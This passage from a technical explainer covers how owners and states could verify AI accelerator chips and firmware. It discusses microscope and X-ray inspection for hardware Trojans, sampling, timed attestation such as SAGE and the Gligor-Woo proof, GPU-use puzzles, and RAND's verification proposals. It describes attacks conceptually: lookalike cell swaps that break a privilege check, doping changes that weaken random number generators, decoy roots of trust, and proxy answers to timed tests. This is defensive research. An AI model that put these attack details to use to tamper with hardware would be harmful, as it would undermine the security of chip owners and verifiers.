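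Chip companies keep their layouts secret, so an owner usually has nothing to compare the silicon with. At level 4, the designer could do the comparison for the owner. At level 5, the owner or someone it trusts would need both the layout and the circuit code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned layout against the circuit code as a problem that still needs research.

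### Taking a chip apart

The most detailed inspections destroy the chip:

1. The owner chooses a chip at random.
2. A laboratory removes the package, then grinds or etches away material to expose a layer of the circuit.
3. A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of overlapping pictures of that layer.
4. The laboratory repeats this for each layer it needs.
5. Software joins the pictures, identifies the cells and wires, and reconstructs the circuit.
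6. The software compares the result with the layout, and people examine the differences.

The microscope can image only the surface, so the laboratory has to remove whatever covers the layer it wants to inspect. It is quicker to image only the lowest layer, which contains the transistors, from the back of the chip. This shows which cells the chip has, but not whether someone rerouted the wires in the layers above.

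### The 2023 test on four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the quicker method on chips from four manufacturing generations, named after feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Moos had designed the chips during earlier research, so the team had the chips and their layouts.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so they changed the design files instead. Each genuine chip then differed from its file in ten places. In four, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip and the file had different cells. A separate team then looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

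That team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the cells. Its software checked for vias, the vertical connections between layers, in places that should have contained only filler, and compared each working cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
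| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. Dirt was a problem because a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

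These are good results, but the test was easier than a real search in some ways. Each imaged area was only one or two square millimetres, and the changes were at random positions. A real attacker would choose the changes hardest to see.

### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures to find out whether better images would solve the problem. Their software combines up to 50 pictures of each type of cell, keeps the vias that appear in most of them, and compares individual cells with the result.

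The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. On the 28 nm chip, it also reduced false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. But on the 65 nm chip, it increased them from six to more than 5,000 because it mistook bright spots in the pictures for vias. The researchers recommend using both methods together.

They also found pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. The 28 nm chip's cell library had five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. In four of the five 28 nm pairs, one cell outputs its input unchanged and the other inverts it. Sharper images of the same layer would not reliably distinguish the cells in a pair.

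To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor that OpenTitan uses. In the 28 nm version, swapping two cells was enough to make the privilege check always succeed. Any program could then read protected memory or bypass secure boot. The researchers simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it. This Trojan has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden action would expose it. Adding a trigger would require more changes.

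One person with access to the files at the foundry could make such a swap alone. The designer can make the swap visible by avoiding the lookalike cells. For the 28 nm Ibex design, excluding nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013% and the power use by 0.022%. But the designer has to do this before manufacture, so it doesn't help the owner of an existing accelerator.

An attacker can also leave every cell in place and change its doping, the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that such changes could weaken a random number generator based on an Intel design while it still passed its built-in tests. A foundry that did this to an accelerator's generator might be able to guess the UDS of every chip that creates its own. Some electron microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly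 and difficult to use across a whole chip.

### Inspecting newer chips

Published research on reverse-engineering chips is well behind the chips used for AI. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of this research, found 40 publications that disclosed which manufacturing generation they studied. Most covered generations between 180 and 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Companies and intelligence agencies may be able to do more than they publish.

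Newer chips have smaller features and far more of them. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. A microscope that images at one nanometre per pixel and spends two microseconds on each pixel would take 23 days to image one square millimetre. One layer of the whole H100 would take about 52 years and produce 814 terabytes of images. Many microscopes could share the work, but inspecting even one chip completely would be a very large project.

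The lookalike problem may also get worse. The 28 nm cells resembled each other more than cells from older generations did, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that the trend will continue. This is plausible, but they had only one cell library from each generation, so the difference could partly reflect how those libraries were designed.

### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so inspectors can use them to picture a chip in three dimensions without removing its layers one by one. The sharpest pictures come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a building. EPFL's *X-ray world record* describes a 2024 experiment that reached a resolution of 4 nm, fine enough to show individual transistors in a modern chip. But the researchers first had to cut out a piece less than five thousandths of a millimetre wide, which damaged the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging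 advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours. An upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour.

Faster methods show less detail. Nano-laminography, in which the chip rotates around a tilted axis, suits flat samples because the X-rays never cross the chip edge-on. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (2025) describes imaging a 20 µm-wide square of an unpackaged chip in about a minute at a resolution of 50 nm.

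Some laboratories are building X-ray tools that don't need a synchrotron. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, imaged part of a 130 nm chip at NIST in just over ten hours, down from about 240 hours with their previous detector. They still had to thin the chip first. They write that the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nm.

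Infrared imaging is much cheaper. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera and photographed chips through their backs without taking them off their circuit boards. The pictures show memory blocks and other large structures, but not individual logic gates. The method works only if the back of the silicon is exposed. Some of the newest manufacturing processes, such as Intel's 18A, put power wiring on the back, which would block much of the view.

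The following times assume that each method could continue across a square millimetre at the speed reported or assumed above:

| Method | Finest detail | Time for one square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | 1 nm per pixel | 23 days for each layer |
| Synchrotron, sharpest method | 4 nm | Over 200 years, or about 6 after the upgrade |
| Synchrotron, laminography | 50 nm | 42 hours |
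| NIST's laboratory X-ray tool | 75–80 nm | About 3 years |
| Infrared camera | About 1,000 nm | Seconds |

Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who produced the 4 nm images, agree that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), their paper, proposes speeding them up by using the regular, layered way manufacturers build chips.

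Huang also points out that a dishonest courier could swap a chip on its way back from a remote laboratory, even if the inspection leaves the chip intact. An infrared camera avoids this because the owner can use it in the data centre.

### How many chips to inspect

An owner who has to destroy chips to inspect them can only check a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered, a randomly chosen chip is genuine with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that all *n* chips in a sample are genuine is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so:

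detection chance = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of chips altered | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the share of altered chips is small, the number of samples needed is about three divided by that share. This assumes that the delivery is much larger than the sample and that inspection always detects an altered chip.

Sampling works well against the easiest form of tampering at a foundry, which is altering a mask. A mask is a kind of stencil for printing one layer of a chip, and the foundry reuses it for every wafer. A chip as large as the H100 takes up most of a mask, so an altered mask would put the Trojan in every chip printed with it. Inspecting one or two chips could then be enough to find it.

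Destructively inspecting a random sample of chips works badly against an attack on one particular chip. An attacker could edit the wiring of a finished chip with a focused ion beam, or swap in a chip from a small separate batch. If one accelerator in a delivery of 100,000 were altered, a sample of 299 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of including it, the owner would have to destroy 95,000 accelerators. One altered chip might be enough to steal an AI model, whereas falsifying the records of a whole data centre would probably take many.

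If an inspection recognised an altered chip only half the time, the owner would need 598 samples instead of 299 to detect tampering with 1% of chips. This assumes the misses are random, for instance because of dust. If the attacker used lookalike cells, the inspection would miss the Trojan in every chip, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

The owner also has to choose the sample, and do so after delivery. A foundry that chose the samples could hand over only genuine chips, and a carrier could swap chips after an inspection at the factory. Inspection destroys the sampled chips, and the owner has to pay for them. At $30,000 each, 299 accelerators would cost about $9 million. Imaging one square millimetre of each for 36 hours, as in the 28 nm test, would take one microscope about 15 months.

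### Inspecting only the root of trust

Inspecting only the root of trust and the read-only memory that holds its first code would save time. If these took up one square millimetre of an H100-sized chip, imaging one layer of that area would take 23 days, compared with 52 years for one layer of the whole chip.

The boot ROM is especially worth checking because nothing measures the code in it. In many designs, each bit is a physical feature, such as the presence or absence of a connection, so an inspector can read the code from images of the chip and compare it with the designer's published version. Some ROMs instead store bits as differences in doping, which are visible only after extra treatment.

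But the foundry or designer could build the inspected root of trust correctly and let the rest of the chip bypass it. For example, the chip could send an approved firmware file to the root of trust for measurement and run a different one. Another circuit could also read the same fuses as the root of trust, derive the same keys and sign false reports in its place.

Such a circuit would be easy to hide. A simple processor needs roughly 100,000 transistors, and modern chips fit more than 100 million into a square millimetre. Not counting its memory, the processor would take up about a thousandth of a square millimetre, or about a millionth of the area of an H100.

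Huang describes a similar problem with chips that test themselves, since a Trojan could include extra circuitry that returns the correct test results. Huang proposes making each result also depend on the chip's normal operation, so that faking it takes a larger circuit, and then looking for that circuit with infrared light. By a rough estimate, a few extra bits would be enough to make the Trojan visible on a 28 nm chip. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI accelerator, where the same circuit would be much smaller.

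The inspector should therefore also follow the block's connections to the fuses, the reset and debug signals, and the processor that runs the approved firmware. A coarser scan of the remaining area could then reveal unexpected memory or logic. These checks make a decoy harder to build, but they can't rule one out unless the inspector knows what the rest of the chip should contain.

### Open designs, formal verification and trusted foundries

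Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra help with inspection because anyone can read their circuit code. Reviewers can look for backdoors in the code, and inspectors know what they should find in the silicon. Huang argues that inspection works best with open designs for this reason.

Publishing a chip's design code doesn't reveal its physical layout. Foundries usually keep their cell libraries confidential, and some parts, such as the source of randomness, depend on the manufacturing process and may stay closed. Owners also can't check a chip as they would a reproducible firmware build, because silicon has no hash to compare. An open root of trust inside a closed accelerator could still be a decoy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for well-reviewed open designs for secure boot, and for their adoption in leading AI chips.

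Formal verification mathematically proves that a design has a stated property, such as never sending the UDS to the debug port. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input, so it could rule out a Trojan that leaks the UDS after receiving a secret 64-bit number. Chip companies also routinely use formal tools to confirm that the list of cells matches the circuit code.

A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state. It is practical for a small root of trust but much harder for a whole accelerator. It also applies only to the design, so a foundry could still add a Trojan during manufacturing.

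A trusted foundry reduces that risk by controlling who can handle the design files and masks. The US Department of Defense started a trusted foundry programme with IBM in 2004. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's factories in 2015, but stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. TSMC makes most leading AI chips, so an owner who insisted on a trusted foundry with older processes would get much slower accelerators.

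The value of accreditation also depends on who grants it. A factory that the US government trusts may reassure an American agency but worry a foreign buyer. Even an honest foundry would manufacture a backdoor that the designer had put in the layout.

An owner could instead have a separate root of trust made at a trusted foundry using an older process. The chip would be small and cheap enough to destroy in large samples, and its larger features would be easier to inspect. In the 2023 test, the researchers found every change in the three older generations. But the accelerator would remain uninspected, and the separate chip could measure only firmware that passed through it or that the accelerator reported accurately.

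## Testing a device without the vendor's keys

A test firm that has copied a chip's secret can forge the chip's attestation reports. Timed attestation avoids this because it doesn't rely on any secret in the device. The verifier gives the device a calculation that involves the contents of its memory and measures how long the answer takes. Hidden code would take up memory or time that the calculation needs, so the answer would be wrong or late.

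### The checksum and the deadline

A typical test has four steps:

1. The verifier has the device load approved code and fill the rest of its memory with random numbers.
2. It sends a random challenge.
3. The device calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on everything in this memory. The challenge determines the order in which the device reads the memory, so nobody can prepare the answer beforehand.
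4. The verifier calculates the same checksum from its own copy of the contents. It accepts the device only if the answers match and the device met the deadline.

Suppose a device has a million words of memory and needs 10 nanoseconds to read each word and add it to the checksum. An unmodified device takes 10 milliseconds (ms), give or take 0.1 ms, so the verifier sets a deadline of 10.3 ms. Now suppose an attacker has replaced 1,000 of the words with malicious code. To produce the right checksum, this code has to keep the original words outside the tested memory and substitute them whenever the checksum needs them. The order of the reads is unpredictable, so the code has to check the address before every read. If each check takes 1 nanosecond, the run takes at least 11 ms and misses the deadline.

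If the answer travelled over a network whose delay varied by 2 ms, the verifier would have to allow more than 12 ms, and the attacker could pass. Repeating the calculation 100 times would solve this, because the attacker's extra work would then add 100 ms, far more than the variation in network delay.

The test also fails if the attacker finds a faster way to calculate the checksum, because the malicious code can then use the time saved. The checksum calculation therefore has to be as fast as the hardware allows.

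### SAGE on an Nvidia GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applied timed attestation to Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. The verifier is protected by Intel's SGX and runs on the same server's CPU. It sends a separate challenge to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors. They read SAGE's own code at unpredictable positions and mix it into the checksum. Each read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. Malicious code could use that time, so SAGE fills it with arithmetic that also affects the checksum.

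Nvidia publishes little about the A100's instructions, so the researchers worked out the instruction format and wrote the checksum in the GPU's machine code. It ran about 230% faster than a version made with Nvidia's own tools. If SAGE had used the slower version, an attacker could have swapped in the faster one and used the time saved to do a lot of hidden work.

To test the timing, the researchers added one instruction that does nothing to the 428 in the checksum loop:

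| | Time |
|---|---|
| Average clean run | 494.1 ms |
| Deadline | 496.4 ms |
| Fastest run with the extra instruction | 496.6 ms |
| Average run with the extra instruction | 497.7 ms |

Even the fastest tampered run missed the deadline, though only by 0.2 ms. About 0.5% of clean runs would also miss it, and the verifier would then repeat the test. The CPU takes much longer than the GPU to calculate the expected answer (102 seconds on the Intel server), but it could do this beforehand because it chooses the challenge.

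After a successful test, the verifier and the GPU establish a shared encryption key, and SAGE's program on the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key. They use the checksum as a short-lived secret in this exchange, because nobody else should be able to calculate it in time. SAGE's program stays in control of the GPU and starts the user's programs itself, so malicious code has no chance to take over between the test and the start of those programs.

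An attacker might still run altered code while calculating the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, SAGE rewrites some of its own instructions in every round, using the current checksum, so the attacker would have to keep changing both copies. But the A100 can clear old instructions from its cache only by overflowing it, which requires a loop of 8,342 instructions. The GPU then runs at 75% of its peak speed, and one extra instruction makes up a much smaller share of each round. The researchers timed the extra instruction only in the version without this defence, so the experiments don't show how small a change the fully protected version would detect.

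Ivanov and colleagues also trust the GPU's circuits and firmware, so SAGE checks a program on the GPU, not the firmware below it. They assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed and that attackers can't use undocumented features. An earlier version, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), allowed for attackers with physical access to the server, but the final version covers only remote attackers who alter software. SAGE doesn't need Nvidia's keys, but a remote owner would still need Intel's to confirm that the verifier is genuine. The TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers, and Intel is retiring SGX.

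### Gligor and Woo's proof

SAGE's checksum is fast, but nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) presents a checksum with such a proof. The method needs no secrets or special security hardware, and it works however much computing power the attacker has. The verifier needs a source of true random numbers and a correct specification of the machine.

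The checksum treats memory as the coefficients of a polynomial:

H = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d (mod p)

Here v₀ to v_d are the words in memory, p is a large prime number and x is a random number from the verifier. The verifier also sends *k* other random numbers, from which the device calculates s₀ to s_d. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR.

The device evaluates the polynomial with Horner's rule, which alternates multiplication and addition. For example, with p = 101, x = 10 and three words that the ⊕ step has turned into 7, 2 and 5, the device calculates 7 × 10 + 2 = 72, then 72 × 10 + 5 = 725. The checksum is the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 18. If the middle word were 3 instead of 2, the checksum would be 28.

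In Gligor and Woo's model of a computer, this calculation takes *k* + 22 words of working space and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* steps. They prove that an attacker who uses less space or less time gets the right answer with probability at most 3/p, or about one in 700 million with 32-bit words. The *k* random numbers fill all the processor's general-purpose registers, the small stores it calculates with, so hidden code has no room there.

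A computer contains many processors, and a network card with malicious firmware could help another processor with its test calculation or reinfect it afterward. The verifier therefore has to test them all with calculations that start and finish at almost the same time. For a system of up to 16 devices, the probability that malware survives one round of testing is less than one in eight million.

The proof assumes exact timing. Gligor and Woo point out that earlier timed tests allowed 0.2% to 2.6% extra time for irregularities, and attackers could exploit that extra time. They remove most irregularities by turning off or clearing the processor's caches. They also want the verifier connected directly to the machine's main bus, so no suspect controller handles the messages.

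On a small ARM computer with 512 megabytes of memory, the calculation took close to 700 seconds with *k* = 64. This test measured only how long the polynomial took to compute and didn't try the whole method against an attacker.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) presents what it describes as the first working system based on this theory. The system checked 192 kilobytes of fast memory on an ARM board in about ten seconds, reading all of it 500 times. Malware that needed room in this memory had to keep swapping itself with data in slower storage, and the delays added up. The system could detect a single malicious instruction, but it needs a fixed clock speed, unmodified hardware, and peripherals that are either trusted or verifiably switched off.

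### The proof on an AI accelerator

An accelerator has far more memory and processors than these computers, but size may not be the main obstacle. The A100 can run 221,184 threads at once, with 32 registers each. In Gligor and Woo's model, *k* = 32 requires 1,128 steps per word of memory, or about 11 trillion steps for the 10 billion words of a 40-gigabyte A100. The GPU's integer units could do that in little more than a second if they never had to wait. A real run would take longer but would probably still be practical.

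The probability of missing malware would also remain manageable. If each thread counted as a separate device, the limit would rise to about one in 1,100 for one round, but three rounds would reduce it to about one in a billion. These estimates assume that the proof carries over to GPUs, which Ivanov and colleagues list as future work. Several of its conditions don't fit current accelerators:

| Condition | Difficulty on an accelerator |
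|---|---|
| Complete and correct specifications | Vendors keep instruction formats and timing details secret |
| Every instruction takes one step | Threads share arithmetic units, and the GPU switches between them |
| Caches off or cleared | The A100's instruction cache can only be overflowed |
| Every processor takes the test together | The GPU's security controllers may run only firmware the vendor has signed |
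| Verifier connected directly to the bus | The owner needs a trusted device in every server |

To test one of the signed controllers, the owner would have to load the checksum program onto it, and the vendor would first have to sign that program. If the vendor refused, the owner could not test the most privileged firmware.

Gligor and Woo leave GPUs out of their count of devices because, they say, GPU malware doesn't survive a restart. That may be true of ordinary GPU programs, but accelerators also have firmware in permanent storage, which an attacker could alter.

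### Puzzles that measure GPU use

Timing can also give an outsider evidence of how someone is using a GPU, which is an easier question than what firmware it runs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider four situations:

- Neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy.
- The server has a protected area for the verifier's software, but the GPU is untrusted.
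- Both use the vendor's confidential computing features.
- The server is trustworthy, but the GPU is not.

They concentrate on the situation with no trusted hardware and test four kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash is below a target | Use of the GPU's general processors and memory |
| Long chains of calculations that must run in order | Use of the general processors |
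| Multiplication of large matrices | Use of the tensor cores, which do most of the work in AI models |
| Hashing a large block of random data | Whether the data is still in the GPU's own memory |

The first three puzzles took longer to solve when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The time for a hash search depends on luck, and its standard deviation equals its average, so the verifier would need about 100 solutions to estimate the average to within 10%. The times for the chains of calculations varied much less.

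The memory puzzle gave the clearest result. The researchers put 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and sent challenges at unpredictable times. When the data was in the server's main memory instead, answers took over 350 ms longer. A model with 72 billion parameters took up so much space that part of the data no longer fit, which was detectable from the delay.

The memory puzzle used little power and hardly slowed models that fit in the remaining memory. But it took up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100, which a legitimate user would have to give up. A smaller block would leave the user more memory, but it would also leave more room for a hidden model.

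The puzzle results are good evidence that a busy GPU behaves differently from an idle one, but they provide little evidence about firmware, because a GPU running malicious firmware that uses few resources could solve every puzzle on time. The researchers haven't set formal thresholds or measured error rates, and they don't present the puzzles as proof that a GPU runs a program correctly.

### Help from another machine

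Timed attestation can also fail if the device passes the challenge to another machine. In the example with a million words, suppose an outside computer takes 8 ms for one run, compared with 10 ms for an honest device, and the messages add 5 ms. Its answer arrives after 13 ms and misses the deadline. But if the verifier repeats the calculation 100 times to compensate for irregular network delays, the outside computer needs only 805 ms, while an honest device needs 1,000 ms. A longer test therefore makes hidden code easier to detect but also makes outside help more effective.

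Ivanov and colleagues propose choosing the number of rounds so that the margin is smaller than the network delay. SAGE's margin was 2.3 ms, but a round trip across a data centre can take well under a millisecond. A clean A100 in the next rack could therefore answer on behalf of a compromised one. A GPU 5% faster would finish the test more than 20 ms sooner. For a 1 ms network delay to cancel that 5% advantage, the whole test would have to take less than about 21 ms, and an extra instruction would then add only about 0.15 ms.

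An owner at the data centre can solve this more simply by disconnecting the server from every network during the test, but other devices inside the server could still help the one being tested. SAGE deals with these by testing the most powerful GPU first and keeping control of each GPU it has tested. This works less well if the server has eight identical GPUs, because an untested one could answer for the first, and passing the work to it might add only microseconds. Testing all eight at once, as Gligor and Woo require, would leave none of them free to help.

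Some related methods erase a device's memory instead of checking it, by making the device store so much random data that malware has no room. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several of them. One group has a security proof that holds even if outside machines can help the device, but at realistic settings it can't guarantee that the device erased nearly all of its memory. Another method guarantees full erasure, but only if the device is isolated.

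A verifier could also try to recognise the GPU that answers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small differences in memory timing, rather than a vendor key, to identify a GPU. Monfared and colleagues propose using rounding errors in calculations, which can distinguish GPU models but not two GPUs of the same model. Both methods might expose a substitute, but they don't show what firmware the GPU runs.

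### Unknown speed and untested circuits

The deadline is meaningful only if the verifier knows the hardware's true maximum speed. SAGE's deadline was 0.5% above the average clean run, and the extra instruction slowed the GPU by 0.7%. If the chip could secretly run 1% faster than its specification, it could execute the extra instruction and still finish on time.

Doku and Dinda measure the normal speed on a reference device they trust. This works if an attacker altered only some of the devices, and only their software. It fails if the designer gave every chip the same hidden faster mode, because the reference device could conceal it too. The owner could measure the clock with separate instruments, but a chip might also contain extra arithmetic units that start only during a test.

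The checksum also doesn't verify memory it doesn't read. SAGE covers 524,288 bytes, about 0.001% of a 40-gigabyte A100's memory. It relies on keeping the GPU too busy to run anything else, but a controller with its own processor and memory could keep working without slowing the checksum. Testing every controller at once would address this only for the controllers the owner knows about. Finding a hidden circuit with its own memory would require a physical inspection.

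A device can also pass the test and then load malicious code from a part the test left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests randomly timed requests that the firmware must answer quickly, so that nobody can remove it between checks without risking detection. This would show that the approved firmware is still there, but not that it is the only code running.

### Using timed tests at each level of distrust

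Timed attestation could be useful at distrust levels 1 to 3, where the owner still trusts the foundry and the designer, because a copied key doesn't help anyone pass a timed test. An owner whose accelerators' keys had leaked could still check the accelerators for malicious code, if it had a trusted local verifier and knew that nobody had replaced the hardware. SAGE doesn't yet provide this check, because it trusts the GPU's firmware.

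Timing alone can't rule out malicious code at level 4 or level 5. At level 4, the foundry could add hidden memory or make the chip faster than designed. At level 5, the designer could do the same and also withhold the specifications and signatures that a complete test needs.

Owners can combine timed tests with signed reports. Ivanov and colleagues argue that the combination is secure if either method is, but this holds only where both check the same thing. If the signed report covers the firmware and the timed test covers a program running above it, a forged report could still conceal malicious firmware.

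## Proving firmware state to a rival government

A company that buys accelerators can usually place some trust in their designer, but a government that wants to check a rival's data centres often can't, because the designer may be working with the rival.

Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size without safety tests. Each needs evidence of what the other's chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes how the chips could provide it. Secure boot would make each chip run only approved firmware. This firmware would log every job and sign certificates stating which code, data and model the job used. The firmware could also limit what the chip can do unless the other state regularly confirmed receiving the certificates.

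The certificates have to be complete as well as accurate. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its certificates account for only 6 million, the other 1.2 million could have gone to a training run on about 1,700 chips all month. This comparison is meaningful only if the approved firmware wrote the certificates, so the agreement depends on proof of firmware state.

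### When every supplier may collude

In the RAND paper's scenario, chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude against the verifier because their government coordinates them. Ordinary attestation relies on at least one of these parties. Several of the security experts RAND interviewed said the scenario differed from the threats they usually consider. But states can negotiate inspections of each other's data centres, an option cloud customers rarely have.

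The verifier fears false reports, while the inspected state fears that the reporting system will let the verifier steal its models or switch off its chips. If China inspected an American data centre that used Nvidia chips, Nvidia would be on the inspected side and could help it cheat. If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre with the same chips, China would have to worry about sabotage by Nvidia. With Huawei chips, the positions would be reversed.

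*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed verification methods, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The RAND paper goes further and lists four problems that arise when the verifier distrusts the designer:

| Problem | What the designer could do | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Keep copies of chip secrets, or sign malicious firmware | Generate keys securely and revoke the designer's signing key |
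| Design | Build in a backdoor | Compare sample chips with the design, and check the design itself |
| Reference values | Supply the measurements of malicious firmware | Emulate an approved boot jointly |
| Stated performance | Understate the chip's speed | Compare it with known chips, or scan it and measure its clock |

### Keys and design

Revoking the designer's signing key would stop the designer from issuing new firmware. The chip would then need to accept a different key, and the RAND paper suggests that the verifier could take over approval. But the inspected state would not want its rival to control its firmware. Dual signing could solve this by requiring a signature from each state.

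The chip also needs the new keys before it revokes the old one, so the states would have to agree on keys before manufacture or use chips with empty key slots.

Revoking a signing key doesn't help if a chip secret has been copied, and the paper offers no specific method for generating secrets that the designer can't learn. Each state could privately enter its own random number, and the chip could hash both numbers together with one of its own, so that neither state would know the result. As with secrets mixed in the factory, this works only if the chip uses the numbers it receives, so somebody has to check the design.

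The verifier could compare a chip's layout with its circuit code by rerunning the software that turned the code into a layout, instead of reconstructing the circuit from pictures. But this software can produce a different result each time, and running it on a single modern design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

RAND also suggests speeding up the microscope work by stripping many copies of the chip at once, each down to a different layer, and by using many electron beams. Some machines that make chip masks have 260,000 beams, but they draw patterns and don't take images. A microscope with that many beams could image one layer of an H100 in under two hours, compared with 52 years for a single beam.

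Even good images of a chip may not be enough to rule out tampering. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), concludes that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. The survey covers attacks such as changing the doping and swapping a piece of silicon inside the package. Design checks are plausible for a small root of trust, but nobody has yet shown that they work for a whole accelerator.

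### Producing reference values together

Independent builders can't calculate reference values for firmware whose source is secret. For this case, the RAND paper proposes that the two states emulate an approved boot on a machine that keeps the code confidential. This could work as follows:

1. The inspected state loads its encrypted firmware onto a computer that both states have checked.
2. A program that both states have read imitates the chip's boot. It hashes each stage and extends the registers as the chip would.
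3. The computer releases only the final register values.
4. The verifier compares these values with signed reports from the real chips.

The inspected state reveals almost nothing about its code, because a register value is only 48 bytes long on a chip like Caliptra.

The emulation shows which measurement a firmware file produces, but not whether the file is harmless. If the inspected state loaded malicious firmware, the emulation would measure it correctly, and every chip running it would match. The verifier therefore also needs to test the code inside the computer and receive a result as short as "pass" or "fail". An automated test of secret code is weaker than a public review, since nobody on the verifier's side can investigate anything odd in the code.

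The emulator also has to reproduce everything the chip measures, including its settings. Otherwise, every honest chip would fail, and the verifier might mistake the failure for cheating.

It is harder to give both states a reason to trust the computer. Confidential computing is designed to protect the code, but attacks such as TEE.fail have defeated it. According to the RAND paper, such technology is secure only on machines the verifier has other reasons to trust.

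Physical protection seems more practical here. In RAND's plan for a jointly secured cluster, the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected state controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks what people carry out. Emulating a boot should need only one ordinary computer, which would be much easier to protect than a cluster. The states could also repeat the emulation on computers from different suppliers and compare the results.

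All this gives the verifier a trustworthy reference value, but the real chip still measures its own firmware. RAND therefore suggests physically scanning the memory that stores the first bootloader.

### Stated performance

Suppose a designer states that a chip can do 1,000 units of work an hour when it can really do 1,200. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips could finish all its declared work and still have spare capacity equal to 2,000 chips at the stated speed, even though the certificates would appear to account for every chip-hour.

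Comparing the chip with a known one is only an approximate check and, like timed tests, could miss a hidden faster mode. To set a more exact limit on the chip's speed, the verifier could scan it to count its arithmetic units and measure its clock from outside, for instance from its electromagnetic emissions. Extra computation also normally uses extra electricity, so a power meter would make a large hidden reserve of computing capacity harder to use.

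### Between one check and the next

An operator could start approved firmware on Monday, replace it on Tuesday, train a forbidden model and restore the approved firmware before Friday's check. The boot records from Monday and from the restoration would both be correct. The RAND paper suggests several ways to show that the approved firmware ran the whole time.

The simplest option is a firmware update that permanently prevents anyone from switching off secure boot. Vendors have tried this, and attackers found ways around it.

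A second option is a counter that goes up by one every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The verifier reads it at each visit and expects no change. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to its starting value in less than three seconds, so an operator could hide a firmware swap by timing it. A 64-bit counter would take about 390 years. The count must survive a power cut, which is difficult for a number that changes so quickly. A practical version might permanently record only that unapproved firmware had started.

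Current accelerators lack these features. Monfared and colleagues write that the H100 has no sealed logging, and that someone with enough control over the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters.

Randomly timed queries could detect firmware swaps without a new counter. Suppose a chip receives one query an hour on average, at unpredictable times, and must answer within a second. If queries arrived exactly on the hour, the operator could run unapproved firmware between them. With random timing, and if restoring the approved firmware takes two minutes, any query that arrives during a swap exposes the operator. A ten-minute swap would go undetected about 85% of the time, but a three-day swap would almost certainly be detected. Queries therefore suit agreements about large training runs, which last for weeks or months.

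A different chip could answer in place of the one under test, which is also a problem for timed tests. The verifier may also be unable to send queries from abroad if the data centre has an air gap, which cuts it off from outside networks to protect its secrets. The verifier might instead place a sealed device inside the building to send the queries.

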